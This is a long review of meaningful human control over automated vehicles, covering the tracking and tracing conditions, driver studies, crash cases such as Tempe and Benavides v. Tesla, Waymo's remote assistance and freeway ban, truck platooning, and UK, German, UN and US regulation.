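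The researchers sorted the answers into thirteen kinds of reason and placed them on Michon's three levels, plus a moral level above them. Ten concern how the car treats people and its surroundings: safety, traffic rules, efficiency, comfort, fairness, the environment, local customs, courteous behaviour, public acceptance and communication with other road users. The other three concern how the car and driver divide the work, such as giving enough warning before a takeover. Five of the thirteen rest on the remarks of a single expert, so the list shows the range of reasons better than it shows how widely experts share them.

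Experts who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Those who expected it to overtake gave a wider mix of reasons, and several thought the driver would take over and do it herself. The same reason could support either action. For example, safety favoured waiting because overtaking is risky, but it also favoured overtaking because a slow car disrupts the traffic behind it. The applicable law was also unclear. One expert said UK rules allow drivers to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph.

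From these answers, the team drew three principles:

- Safety always comes first.
- If strict obedience to the law gets in the way of legitimate values such as comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, the car should do what is practical, provided that safety is fully maintained.
- Obeying the law remains the default, but carefully limited departures may be justified when it conflicts with higher-priority values.

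These principles allow the car to cross the line, whereas the simplest reading of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's rules keeps it behind the cyclist. The researchers conclude that a fixed ranking of reasons would be hard to apply and that cars need to respond to context. But this flexibility makes a car less predictable to others, and some of the experts valued rule-following for that predictability.

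The support for overtaking is also weaker than it may seem. The team asked the 18 experts what the car would do, not what it should do, so they volunteered any views on what it should do. The study cites six who thought the car should overtake and one, the specialist in law, who thought it should not. All but one of the 18 worked in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain, and the team did not set out to interview regulators, insurers or people affected as cyclists. The principles come from a single traffic scenario and still need testing in others.

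The condition that safety be "fully maintained" is also hard to meet, because moving into the opposite lane nearly always adds some risk. One of the experts pointed out that a car aiming for zero risk might never move. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable for the sake of arriving on time.

### Which reasons count, and whose are they?

The interview study defines reasons as considerations that justify an action, rather than whatever moves a person to act. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022), the source of this distinction, distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires on which someone acts, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. In the paper's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If the day stays dry, she had a motivating reason but no normative one.

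The difference matters on the road, where a passenger may want to overtake because she believes the opposite lane is empty. If a motorcycle is approaching, a car that tracks her motivating reason pulls out, while one that tracks her normative reasons stays in its lane.

Veluwenkamp complains that work on tracking blurs the distinction between normative and motivating reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale consists largely of intentions, plans and norms, which he says are not strictly reasons at all. He argues that tracking must concern normative reasons because of the theory of responsibility it is based on. A person with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes that the drug will provide one. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, she would be fully in control, but she lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons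 she has to stop.

He keeps the scale but applies it to normative reasons, which can also be proximal or distal. A driver can be wrong about a proximal reason, such as whether steering right leads to her exit, or a distal one, such as whether an early night will help her career.

Some philosophers object that what a person has reason to do always depends on what she wants. Veluwenkamp answers that many of them mean what she would want under ideal conditions. On that view, a car that follows her actual intentions still follows the wrong thing. His only reply to those who think reasons depend on actual wants is that he has exposed an assumption behind meaningful human control.

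His reading seems to conflict with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of the commander, who ignored a strong normative reason not to attack but still controlled his weapon. A defender could reply that responsiveness is a capacity, and that a commander can have it and still choose to do wrong.

The question of whose reasons the car tracks leads to a second challenge, which Veluwenkamp sets out as an argument with three premises:

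1. **Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.** To close a responsibility gap, it is not enough that somebody is responsible if nobody can work out who.
2. **Tracking plays an important role in attributing that responsibility.** Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that identifying whose reasons a system responds to helps to determine who controls it. Earlier work on truck platoons tied drivers' responsibility to how fully the vehicle responds to their intentions.
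3. **If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play this role.** A reason is agent-neutral if it applies to everyone in the same circumstances. If I should visit my mother because she is *my* mother, the reason is agent-relative. If I should visit her because it would create a certain amount of happiness, the reason is agent-neutral, and visiting a stranger who would enjoy it as much would be just as good.

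This account of meaningful human control is therefore incompatible with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral. Classical utilitarianism is one such theory, since it gives everyone the same moral reason to bring about as much happiness as possible. In the cyclist case, the driver, the cyclist, the designer and the lawmaker would all have the same moral reason to favour whichever option was best overall, so the table would need only one row instead of four. If the car overtook and hit somebody, we could not single anybody out by asking whose reasons it had tracked.

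One of Veluwenkamp's three replies is to deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, as many writers on meaningful human control seem to assume, but this ties a design standard to one side of a long dispute in ethics. Another is to track motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody because they are states of a person's mind. The tracking condition then loses the support of the theory of responsibility it came from, and the car may act on its passenger's mistakes.

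He prefers to drop the second premise. Tracking would then determine how the system should behave, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible. Little is lost in the cyclist case, because the difference in responsibility between the designer and the passenger after a crash depends on what each of them knew and could have done, which tracing already covers. It would also be unfair to blame the passenger for an overtake merely because it suited her wish to be on time.

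These replies leave open what the car should do when good reasons conflict. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that reasons sometimes do not determine what to do, and that such cases make both tracking and tracing harder to achieve. For example, if the reasons for waiting and for overtaking cannot be compared, a car might do either without ignoring anyone's reasons, but its designer still has to program one of them.

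### What tracking adds to a safety specification

Carmakers already have safety benchmarks. UNECE, the UN body that develops international vehicle regulations, uses models of a "competent and careful" human driver to judge how an automated car responds to events such as another vehicle cutting in or the one ahead braking. The measures include the time gap to the vehicle in front and the time left before a collision. Everyone benefits if the car does well here. With the cyclist, both waiting and overtaking may avoid a collision, so the designer can't use the benchmark to choose between them. Tracking requires her to state whose reasons count, how the car will handle conflicts between them, and why.

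Tracking also widens the group of people a designer has to consider. Santoni de Sio and colleagues contrast it with "controllability" in ISO 26262, a safety standard for the car industry, and with the road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968. They read all of these as centring on one operator who can directly steer the vehicle. A designer could meet that demand with a good steering wheel and brakes without considering the cyclist, much as hospital software can fail to consider the patient.

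To test tracking, the designer also needs to change a reason and check whether the car's behaviour changes appropriately. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) did this in *CARE-Drive* with three OpenAI models that take images and text. They gave each model the cyclist scene and asked it to decide whether to overtake. When the road was otherwise empty and the instructions stated no reasons, all three models stayed behind the cyclist every time. When the instructions included the thirteen kinds of reason from the interview study, the largest model, GPT-4.1, overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when the researchers also told it to reason step by step.

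The team then added an oncoming vehicle and varied the details. A statistical model fitted to GPT-4.1's decisions put the chance of overtaking at about 12% when the gap was shortest and 74% when it was longest. With the shortest gap, adding a car behind raised the chance to 35%, but telling GPT-4.1 that the passenger was in a hurry lowered it to under 6%. A designer might decide that the car should ignore a passenger's hurry, but it is hard to see why hurry should count against overtaking. Asking for an explanation of only a few sentences had an even larger effect, cutting the chance to 0.2%, although people on the road have no reason to care how long the explanation is.

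Newer models were already available at the time, and the researchers had picked the model and prompt that best matched the experts' preferred action, so these figures are weak evidence about other driving systems. But they show that a system can respond well to some reasons, wrongly to another, and strongly to something that is not a reason, and that a record of collisions might not reveal any of this.

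If designers cannot settle a conflict acceptably, they can exclude that situation from the car's moral operational design domain. George and colleagues say that when a car leaves this domain, control and responsibility should pass properly to a person. For the car behind the cyclist, that would mean asking the driver to decide, which works only if she has been paying enough attention to judge whether the lane is clear.

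## Tracing in partial automation: whether the driver can answer for the car

A driver can take a decision back from her car only if she is ready to do so. With partial automation, the law and the manufacturer assume that she always is. That makes her the obvious candidate to meet the tracing condition, but the design of these cars makes it hard for her to stay ready.

### Why watching is harder than driving

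Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* that a driver whose only task is to monitor the car has too little to do, which temporarily lowers her capacity to monitor it. She loses situational awareness, her sense of what is around the car and what is about to happen. Her attention drifts, sometimes to something else entirely. If she then has to intervene, she reacts late and sometimes incoherently.

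Drivers have little choice in this. Calvert and colleagues attribute it to how human cognition works, so telling drivers to concentrate will not help much. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". A reliable machine gives its operator less practice and less reason to stay alert, yet the operator is there for the rare occasions when it fails.

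### Turning tracing into a check

To judge whether a driver satisfies the tracing condition, Calvert and colleagues at Delft divide understanding a car into knowing what the system can do and having the skill to use it properly. A driver may know that her car can miss a stationary lorry and still be unable to brake in time when it does.

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, drew up a more specific check from Tesla's instructions to its users:

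- **Knowledge:** the driver knows to stay alert and keep both hands on the steering wheel.
- **Capability:** the driver can take corrective action at any time.
- **Moral awareness:** the driver accepts responsibility for operating the car.

These criteria are easy to apply, but they follow Tesla's rules more closely than they follow the original condition. A driver can know where to put her hands without knowing when the car is likely to fail. The researchers also checked only drivers, because Tesla's guidelines make drivers responsible. But a manufacturer should not be able to settle who is in control by writing a manual. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a designer could satisfy the tracing condition instead of the driver.

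### Three crashes and a prosecution

Calvert and colleagues looked for such a person in three crashes. The first was the fatal Tesla crash of 2016. In the second, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In the third, two months later, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked police car in California. This last case is the least informative, because the team had only police statements from press reports and did not know what the driver had been doing.

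The Uber car was a Volvo running experimental software, with an operator behind the wheel to intervene if the software failed. The car detected the pedestrian, who was crossing with a bicycle, about six seconds before the collision. The software did not determine that the car had to brake until 1.3 seconds before the collision. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the software was driving, and the system could not alert the operator to brake. She was distracted and reacted less than a second before the impact.

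The team concluded that nobody satisfied the tracing condition in any of the three crashes. The drivers could be expected to know that others might blame them, but they could not supervise as reliably as the design required. The manufacturers knew the limits of their systems, having published them, but used disclaimers to pass responsibility to drivers. A car can hand control back whether or not the driver is ready, so looking only at who was operating the controls would not reveal this gap.

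Calvert and colleagues extend this conclusion to all cars from Level 1 to Level 3, but three crashes are not enough evidence for that. They used general research on attention, and the fact that nobody avoided the collision, to infer that the drivers lacked the necessary ability. Looking only at crashes leaves out the journeys on which a driver intervened in time. The team also acknowledges that people driving without automation might have crashed.

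The reason a driver was not paying attention also matters. Somebody who picks up a phone while supervising a car has made a choice much like the drunk driver's, but somebody whose mind wanders after an hour on an empty motorway has not. In Tempe, responsibility could trace back to the operator, if she chose to look away, and also to the people at Uber who disabled the braking and provided no alert.

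Only the operator was prosecuted. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. In its final report of 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its failure to deal with their complacency among the contributing factors.

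### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer, as one did in Miami in August 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

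McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to him and 33% to Tesla. The verdict against Tesla was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. It was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn it. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

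The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three things:

- a geographical limit to stop drivers using Autopilot where the crash happened;
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

All three safeguards are relevant to meaningful human control. The geographical limit would have kept the car within a suitable operational design domain, and the camera would have helped McGee do the job Tesla had given him. Automatic braking would have made the car respond better to a reason everyone involved shared, which was to avoid hitting people.

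Business groups supporting Tesla's appeal think this asks too much of a carmaker. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs identified no car from 2019 that would have prevented the crash, and that ordinary buyers would not have expected these features. Braking for hazards outside the lane might also have made the car stop for things that were not there while another car was close behind. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) challenges only the punitive damages, arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

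The two sides also disagree about what a driver could be expected to know. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which the business groups say overrode the car's driver-assistance features. They also say everybody knew at the time that a driver using such a system had to keep watching the road. But Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site that is openly critical of Tesla here, reports that McGee believed Autopilot would prevent the crash, and blames Tesla's marketing. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 Tesla video, later revealed to have been staged, with the claim that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons".

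Both accounts of McGee's knowledge could be true. A driver can know the rule about watching the road and still overestimate what the car will do if he breaks it. An accelerator that overrides the automation gives the driver authority over the car, but he needs to understand that pressing it removes some of the automation's protection. The accelerator also mattered in another fatal crash. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver of a Model 3 that hit a family's home in Texas had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

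McGee seems to have lacked the understanding that the tracing condition requires, while Tesla understood the system but maintained that he alone was to blame. The jury divided the fault by percentage, but its verdict does not show that anyone could have prevented the crash and knew that doing so was their job. Few such cases reach a jury, and settlements normally leave the division of fault undecided. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported another settlement in September 2026.

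### What Tesla drivers said

To study ordinary driving, Suryana and colleagues reanalysed interviews with people who used Tesla's Autopilot or FSD Beta, the early test version of its Full Self-Driving software. Both are Level 2 systems. FSD Beta could also handle city streets and turns, and Tesla was then giving it only to selected drivers in North America. The 103 interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. The researchers excluded four in German to avoid translation errors and analysed the other 99.

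To assess tracking, they searched the transcripts for passages about four safety features. They compared each driver's description with Tesla's account of what the feature was supposed to do, and noted whether the driver felt safe and trusted it. In more than 80% of the passages about blind-spot monitoring and lane-keeping, the feature worked as intended and the driver was happy with it.

Automatic emergency braking and collision warnings had a more mixed record. Some drivers said these features had saved them from a crash. Others described "phantom braking", in which the car brakes for an obstacle that does not exist, or said the car would have driven over a piece of wood at motorway speed if they had not taken over. Sometimes a feature worked as Tesla intended but still alarmed the driver, as when one car stayed in its lane but passed far too close to parked vehicles.

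This is a narrow test of tracking, because it covers only what drivers and Tesla expected about safety. Cyclists, pedestrians and lawmakers have reasons too, and the interviews contain nothing from them.

For tracing, the researchers looked at how drivers described their own behaviour. Thirty-nine said they kept both hands on the wheel and 13 said they kept one there, in some cases with just enough weight to satisfy the car's sensor. Twenty-six drivers gave different answers for Autopilot and FSD Beta when asked about staying alert, and 28 did when asked about being ready to intervene. Drivers were generally more careful with FSD Beta, which they trusted less, than with Autopilot on the motorway. One felt less prepared on Autopilot because it had "never done as much wrong".

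Drivers' views on responsibility varied much less. The only recurring view, expressed by 19 drivers, was that they were responsible. One driver expected to lose in court if they tried to blame Autopilot. These drivers therefore largely met the moral awareness criterion, but they had difficulty staying ready to act on that awareness.

The pattern suggests a trade-off between tracking and tracing. When engineers fix phantom braking and missed obstacles, the car tracks its driver's reasons better. But the driver has less cause to stay alert, so she is less able to answer for the failures that remain. A car that rarely makes mistakes may therefore be harder to supervise than one that makes them every few minutes.

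Some drivers said automation instead made them more attentive, because they could look further ahead and check their mirrors rather than make constant small corrections. They may be right, but nobody measured where they were looking or how quickly they could respond.

Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system is fully under meaningful human control. The interviews support this only indirectly, because they come from another project in which nobody asked the drivers about meaningful human control. The question about responsibility is missing from the published list of questions, and the researchers inferred it from the answers of drivers who had read it aloud. The counts also show only how many interviewees mentioned something, not how common it was among Tesla drivers.

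The drivers came mainly from online groups for Tesla enthusiasts and answered on recorded video calls. They would have known that saying they typically stay fully alert was the respectable answer. Both the recruitment and the interview setting probably made them sound more careful than they were, so their admissions of inattention are more believable than their claims of vigilance.

### Feeling in control without reacting faster

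George and colleagues used a simulator to measure what drivers did when the automation steered them towards a motorcyclist. They compared haptic shared control, in which driver and automation steer together, with traded control, in which one takes over from the other.

Each driver completed four trials of each kind in random order. They steered but had no pedals. The researchers had told them that the software might cause collisions and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely, so these drivers had more reason to expect trouble than most people driving on a familiar motorway.

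Drivers reacted much faster under shared control, by about 1.3 standard deviations. Their peak force on the wheel was also lower, and they kept a larger time margin before hitting the motorcyclist. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how the team measured it. Under shared control, the team counted a reaction as starting when the driver's force on the wheel first opposed the automation's, and a driver already holding the wheel firmly might oppose a sudden turn before noticing the danger. The larger time margin is better evidence that shared control helped, although that difference was smaller.

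Across trials, slower reactions were associated with higher ratings for having sufficient control, although the team had expected drivers who reacted quickly to feel more in control.

One possible explanation is complacency, since people who feel in control may relax and respond late. George and colleagues doubt this because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings of control. But that comparison does not rule complacency out, because their statistical model had already allowed for the difference between the two kinds of steering, and drivers who felt more in control could still have been slower within each kind. They also suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which may feel more like control.

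The drivers' sense that the car understood them is also a poor guide to tracking. Of 15 predicted links between feelings and behaviour, the data confirmed only that this feeling fell as steering conflict rose. But the car followed a path the researchers had recorded beforehand and did not adjust to individual drivers. A designer could make drivers feel better understood by softening the steering, without making the car respond to any more of their reasons.

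Drivers rated their responsibility fairly high with both kinds of steering. George and colleagues take this to mean that telling drivers they were responsible was enough to make them feel responsible, even where the design may have limited their ability to fulfil that responsibility. This fits the Tesla interviews, in which drivers accepted responsibility much more consistently than they stayed alert.

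With only 24 drivers, the experiment cannot establish that people who feel in control are generally slower, but it does give a reason to measure what drivers can do rather than rely on how they feel. Complaints about a stiff wheel are still useful, since a driver may hesitate to take over if the car resists her. But a manufacturer that wants to show that drivers can supervise its cars should have to show how often they notice a failure and how quickly they correct it.

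### Giving the driver a job she can do

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is the most direct way to stop her looking away. A steering-wheel sensor detects only force, so a resting hand can satisfy it. A camera might have detected the distraction in Tempe and Key Largo. Suryana and colleagues recommend combining several such checks and making reminders stricter on motorways, where drivers trust the automation most, but they did not test this. Even with monitoring, a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

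Training would help most with knowledge. In a simulator, drivers could practise responding to failures and learn, for example, what happens to the automatic braking when they press the accelerator. Training is less likely to prevent the loss of vigilance, which comes from having too little to do. The Tempe operator's job was to supervise the car, and she still looked away.

Shared steering addresses that cause by giving the driver something to do. The simulator results are encouraging, but several of the Tesla drivers valued automation because it spared them the constant small corrections that shared steering would bring back. One driver in the simulator felt that the wheel forced her into certain moves, and felt less responsible as a result. The experiment also tested only mistakes made by the automation, not by the driver. If the car detects a vehicle in the driver's blind spot that she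 has not seen, her push on the wheel could cause a crash.

Moving liability to the manufacturer addresses a different part of the problem. The manufacturer knows how the system fails and chooses how much to ask of the driver. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule linking responsibility to ability makes it unfair to put all the blame on a driver who had a second to act after an hour with nothing to do, although George and colleagues note that observers tend to do so. If the manufacturer expects to pay for such crashes, it has more reason to install a camera or limit where the system works instead of relying on a disclaimer.

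The business groups supporting Tesla call such large verdicts an "innovation tax". They fear that manufacturers will leave out useful safety features if offering one obliges them to offer every other. This worry is fair when a feature helps most drivers and one of them misuses it recklessly, but weaker when the design predictably leads to inattention, because the manufacturer could have planned for it. Still, damages are paid after a crash, so liability improves control only if it changes the car or how people use it.

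Calvert and colleagues suggest that the authorities that approve vehicles should examine this before a car goes on sale. An authority could test whether an ordinary driver can do what the design requires, and refuse approval if she can't. Some researchers would go further and ban any car that needs an immediate response from a person who has only been watching. Carmakers would then have to keep the driver involved in the driving or build a car that doesn't need a driver.

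## Control without a driver: makers, remote staff and the law

A robotaxi at Level 4 has no driver whose attention could lapse. People still make decisions about the car, but they make them elsewhere and often much earlier. Five groups are candidates for control:

| Who | What they decide | When |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | The destination, and whether to ask for help | During the trip |
| Designer | How the software drives, and on which roads and in what conditions | Before launch and with each update |
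| Fleet company | Where to offer rides, when to suspend them and how remote staff work | Day to day |
| Remote assistant | How to answer a request from the car | Within seconds |
| Regulator | Whether the company may operate, and within what limits | Before launch and after incidents |

The passenger is the weakest candidate for meaningful human control. The car tracks her wish to get somewhere, but she cannot know where its software is likely to fail. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, said people get into these cars expecting them to work perfectly, but should not expect that. Responsibility for a crash cannot trace back to the passenger unless she interferes with the car.

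### How remote assistance works

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. The replies describe a similar division of labour. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that staff give Aurora's driverless trucks information or advice when a truck requests it, and that the truck follows the advice only if it can do so safely.

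Waymo, which then had more than 3,000 robotaxis in six US cities, gave more detail. According to its letter to Markey, a request goes through these steps:

1. The software encounters an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed.
2. The request goes to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of request.
3. The software stays in charge of the car while it waits, and usually resolves the question before anyone answers.
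4. If it doesn't, the agent looks at the scene through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a path. Tasks range from checking whether the car is clean to finding a way round an obstacle.
5. The software uses, delays or rejects the advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a car put off taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.
6. The agent returns to a pool and takes the next request, which may come from any car.

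The exchange usually takes seconds. The car steers, brakes and avoids collisions on its own, and it is designed to find a safe place to pull over if it loses its connection. Zoox, another robotaxi company, lets its staff see and hear what its cars' sensors pick up, and shows them the software's planned next move.

Some remote staff can also move a car. Tesla's staff may take direct control as a last resort, starting from a standstill and driving at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

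Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, or one for roughly every 43 cars in the fleet. This ratio doesn't measure workload, because agents aren't assigned cars to watch and some of the fleet is always off the road. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether 70 agents have time to spare or barely keep up.

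### One wrong answer

A single answer from a remote agent can matter a great deal. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the US crash investigators' preliminary findings on one such case. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent an agent in Michigan a prompt about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out. It did not hit anyone. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

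Markey's office thinks the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the pictures. Neither problem is likely to explain the incident. Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines, and a delay of a fraction of a second matters little when the car is stopped in front of a bus.

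The check on advice may be weak in cases like this one, where the software had requested help identifying what its sensors detected. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but here the software probably had little evidence with which to contradict the agent.

The remote assistant therefore improves tracking, but only when the car requests help. Waymo's agents do not monitor the cars, so if the software makes an error with high confidence, nobody learns of it until afterwards. Agents do respond after a crash. The NTSB found that when a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

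The car's action is harder to trace to the agent. Waymo retests its agents every six months and withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake until they have retrained, so the agent in Michigan presumably knew that somebody would check the answer. But an agent can be good at identifying buses without knowing what the software will do with a "No". Waymo also maintains that the software, not the agent, makes the driving decisions. It makes more sense to look to the people at Waymo who decided that one "No" was enough to send a car past a school bus. They could have required a second opinion, or had the car wait until the bus left.

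### The company, the regulator and the freeway

Designers and managers are better placed than remote staff to meet the tracing condition. They can study the system for months, and they know that regulators and courts may hold them to account. Waymo also employs both groups, which makes it harder for the designer and the operator to blame each other.

Makers share control with the state over where and in what conditions a car may drive itself (its operational design domain). Waymo told California's utilities commission that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had approved a larger domain on 21 November 2025, including San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public the same month.

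Later events at Waymo are a good test of both conditions. According to Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, Waymo stopped the freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software fix and resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction closure south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo had recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars by the end of the month.

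A road authority closes a lane to protect the people working in it. The cars did not reliably respond to that reason, so tracking failed, even if the fleet's overall crash record is good. Designers can't foresee every such reason. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations they have no scripted response for as the service spreads to more cities.

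Tracing looks better here, at least from May onwards. People at Waymo knew about the weakness by then, and in July somebody decided that the fix was good enough. Tracing is meant to find this kind of deliberate decision by people in a position to understand the risk, although the public does not know who made it or on what evidence.

The regulator's control is slower and cruder. The ban came six days after the first of the November incidents, and it protects road workers by keeping the cars away from them. Before the DMV lifts the ban, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, so the DMV depends on the company for much of what it knows about the software. Meanwhile, Nusca reports, Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

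### A driver in the cab who cannot drive

Truck platooning is a harder case because a person still sits in every cab. The trucks follow a lead truck closely to reduce air resistance and save fuel, and they receive data on its movements by wireless link. *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018) considers a gap of 0.3 seconds, or about 7 metres at 80 km/h. A following driver can let go of the wheel and pedals but is supposed to monitor the system.

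She can hardly do so, because the truck in front blocks her view and 0.3 seconds is too short for her to react in an emergency. Research they cite found that drivers may need up to 20 seconds to regain a good picture of the traffic, and sometimes more than 30 to take over. They conclude that the lead driver should be responsible for sudden evasive manoeuvres, and that a following driver should not be responsible for her truck's physical movement while it is in the platoon.

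They test this view on an invented trip to the port of Rotterdam. The lead driver dislikes the signposted exit and secretly plans to take the next one. A few of the following drivers notice, take the wheel and leave at the correct exit. The rest follow the lead driver and get stuck in a provincial town. Their boss fires everyone who arrives late because each of them had a steering wheel.

According to the Delft analysis, only the lead driver had meaningful control. The platoon responded to his reasons, he understood that the others would follow, and he knew he would have to answer for the route. The following drivers also wanted to reach Rotterdam, but their trucks were built to respond to the lead driver's plan. Calvert and colleagues go further and argue that even the drivers who turned off in time lacked meaningful control. Their trucks obeyed the steering wheel, but would have carried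 them past the exit if they had looked away for a moment.

This last step is debatable. A missed exit is not an emergency, and drivers who noticed the mistake and corrected it seem to have had a good deal of control over their trucks. The boss also has a better case against the others than he would after a crash, because reading a road sign takes less skill than braking within 0.3 seconds. In an emergency, though, a following driver is closer to a robotaxi passenger than to the driver of an ordinary truck.

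The proposed remedy is to give each truck its own driver's destination. The truck would follow the leader only while their plans were compatible and would otherwise leave the platoon automatically. The lead driver would also receive information about the other trucks and their drivers, and the following drivers would get a warning well before they had to take over.

### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly dealt with a narrower question, namely whom the state can penalise, or a victim sue, when there is no driver.

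Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every self-driving vehicle to have an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If someone sits in the driving seat as the "user-in-charge", they cannot be prosecuted for the car's driving while the system is engaged, but they must take over when the car properly signals them to. A licensed operator must oversee journeys that have no user-in-charge. The company must also nominate an individual responsible for the safety information it gives the government, who can be prosecuted if that information is false or incomplete.

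That last rule comes close to tracing, because it gives a particular person a strong reason to find out what the system can do. But the government planned to bring in the full scheme, including the Act's main duties, only in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

Germany's law on driverless vehicles, in force since 2021, requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off from outside and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor need not watch the vehicle continuously. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself in a safe state, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The vehicle must also refuse any instruction that would endanger people. Calvert and colleagues, in their guide for carmakers and road authorities, imagine a similar arrangement in which a traffic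 centre lets a car cross a solid line to get round double-parked vehicles.

The German law fits the tracing condition best of the laws discussed here. The 2022 regulations required the supervisor to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, and the supervisor has explicit legal duties. However, the supervisor may learn of a problem only if the vehicle reports it, a weakness shared with Waymo's arrangement. Responsibility for a hazard the software misses has to trace back to the manufacturer, which must assess the risks before the vehicle is approved.

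UN rules deal mainly with vehicles. The 1968 road traffic convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, but since July 2022 an automated system has been able to meet this requirement if it complies with national law. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Negotiators aimed to adopt a broader regulation for automated driving in June 2026. It would require manufacturers to present a structured safety argument and let authorities audit how they manage safety. Such regulations enter into force at least six months after a vote, so this one could not bind manufacturers before the end of 2026. Audits could help authorities identify who made a decision, but the approval covers a company's product.

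In the United States, the states decide who may operate, while the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, oversees vehicle defects and recalls. In March 2026, Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. Markey's proposed federal Stay in Your Lane Act of 2025 would make manufacturers define where their systems can operate safely and keep them there. The 2026 version of the SELF DRIVE Act, another federal proposal, would require a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Unlike the German law, neither proposal requires a named person with the knowledge and authority to intervene. California lets its police send a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

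Most of these rules make it easier to identify who should pay or be punished. In *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025) warn that naming a liable party does not establish where responsibility lies, and that the underlying problem may then persist. A company might treat fines as a running cost while nobody inside it has the job of preventing the next incident.

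### What the Delft researchers propose

Calvert and Zgonnikov's proposals come from a workshop with 11 invited experts from industry, government and research. The experts broadly agreed on them but did not rank them:

- **Continuous driver assessment.** Drivers would have regular checks as the software in their cars changes, perhaps using simulators as airline pilots do.
- **Dynamic certification.** Authorities would assess a vehicle's behaviour again whenever an update changed it, instead of approving the vehicle once.
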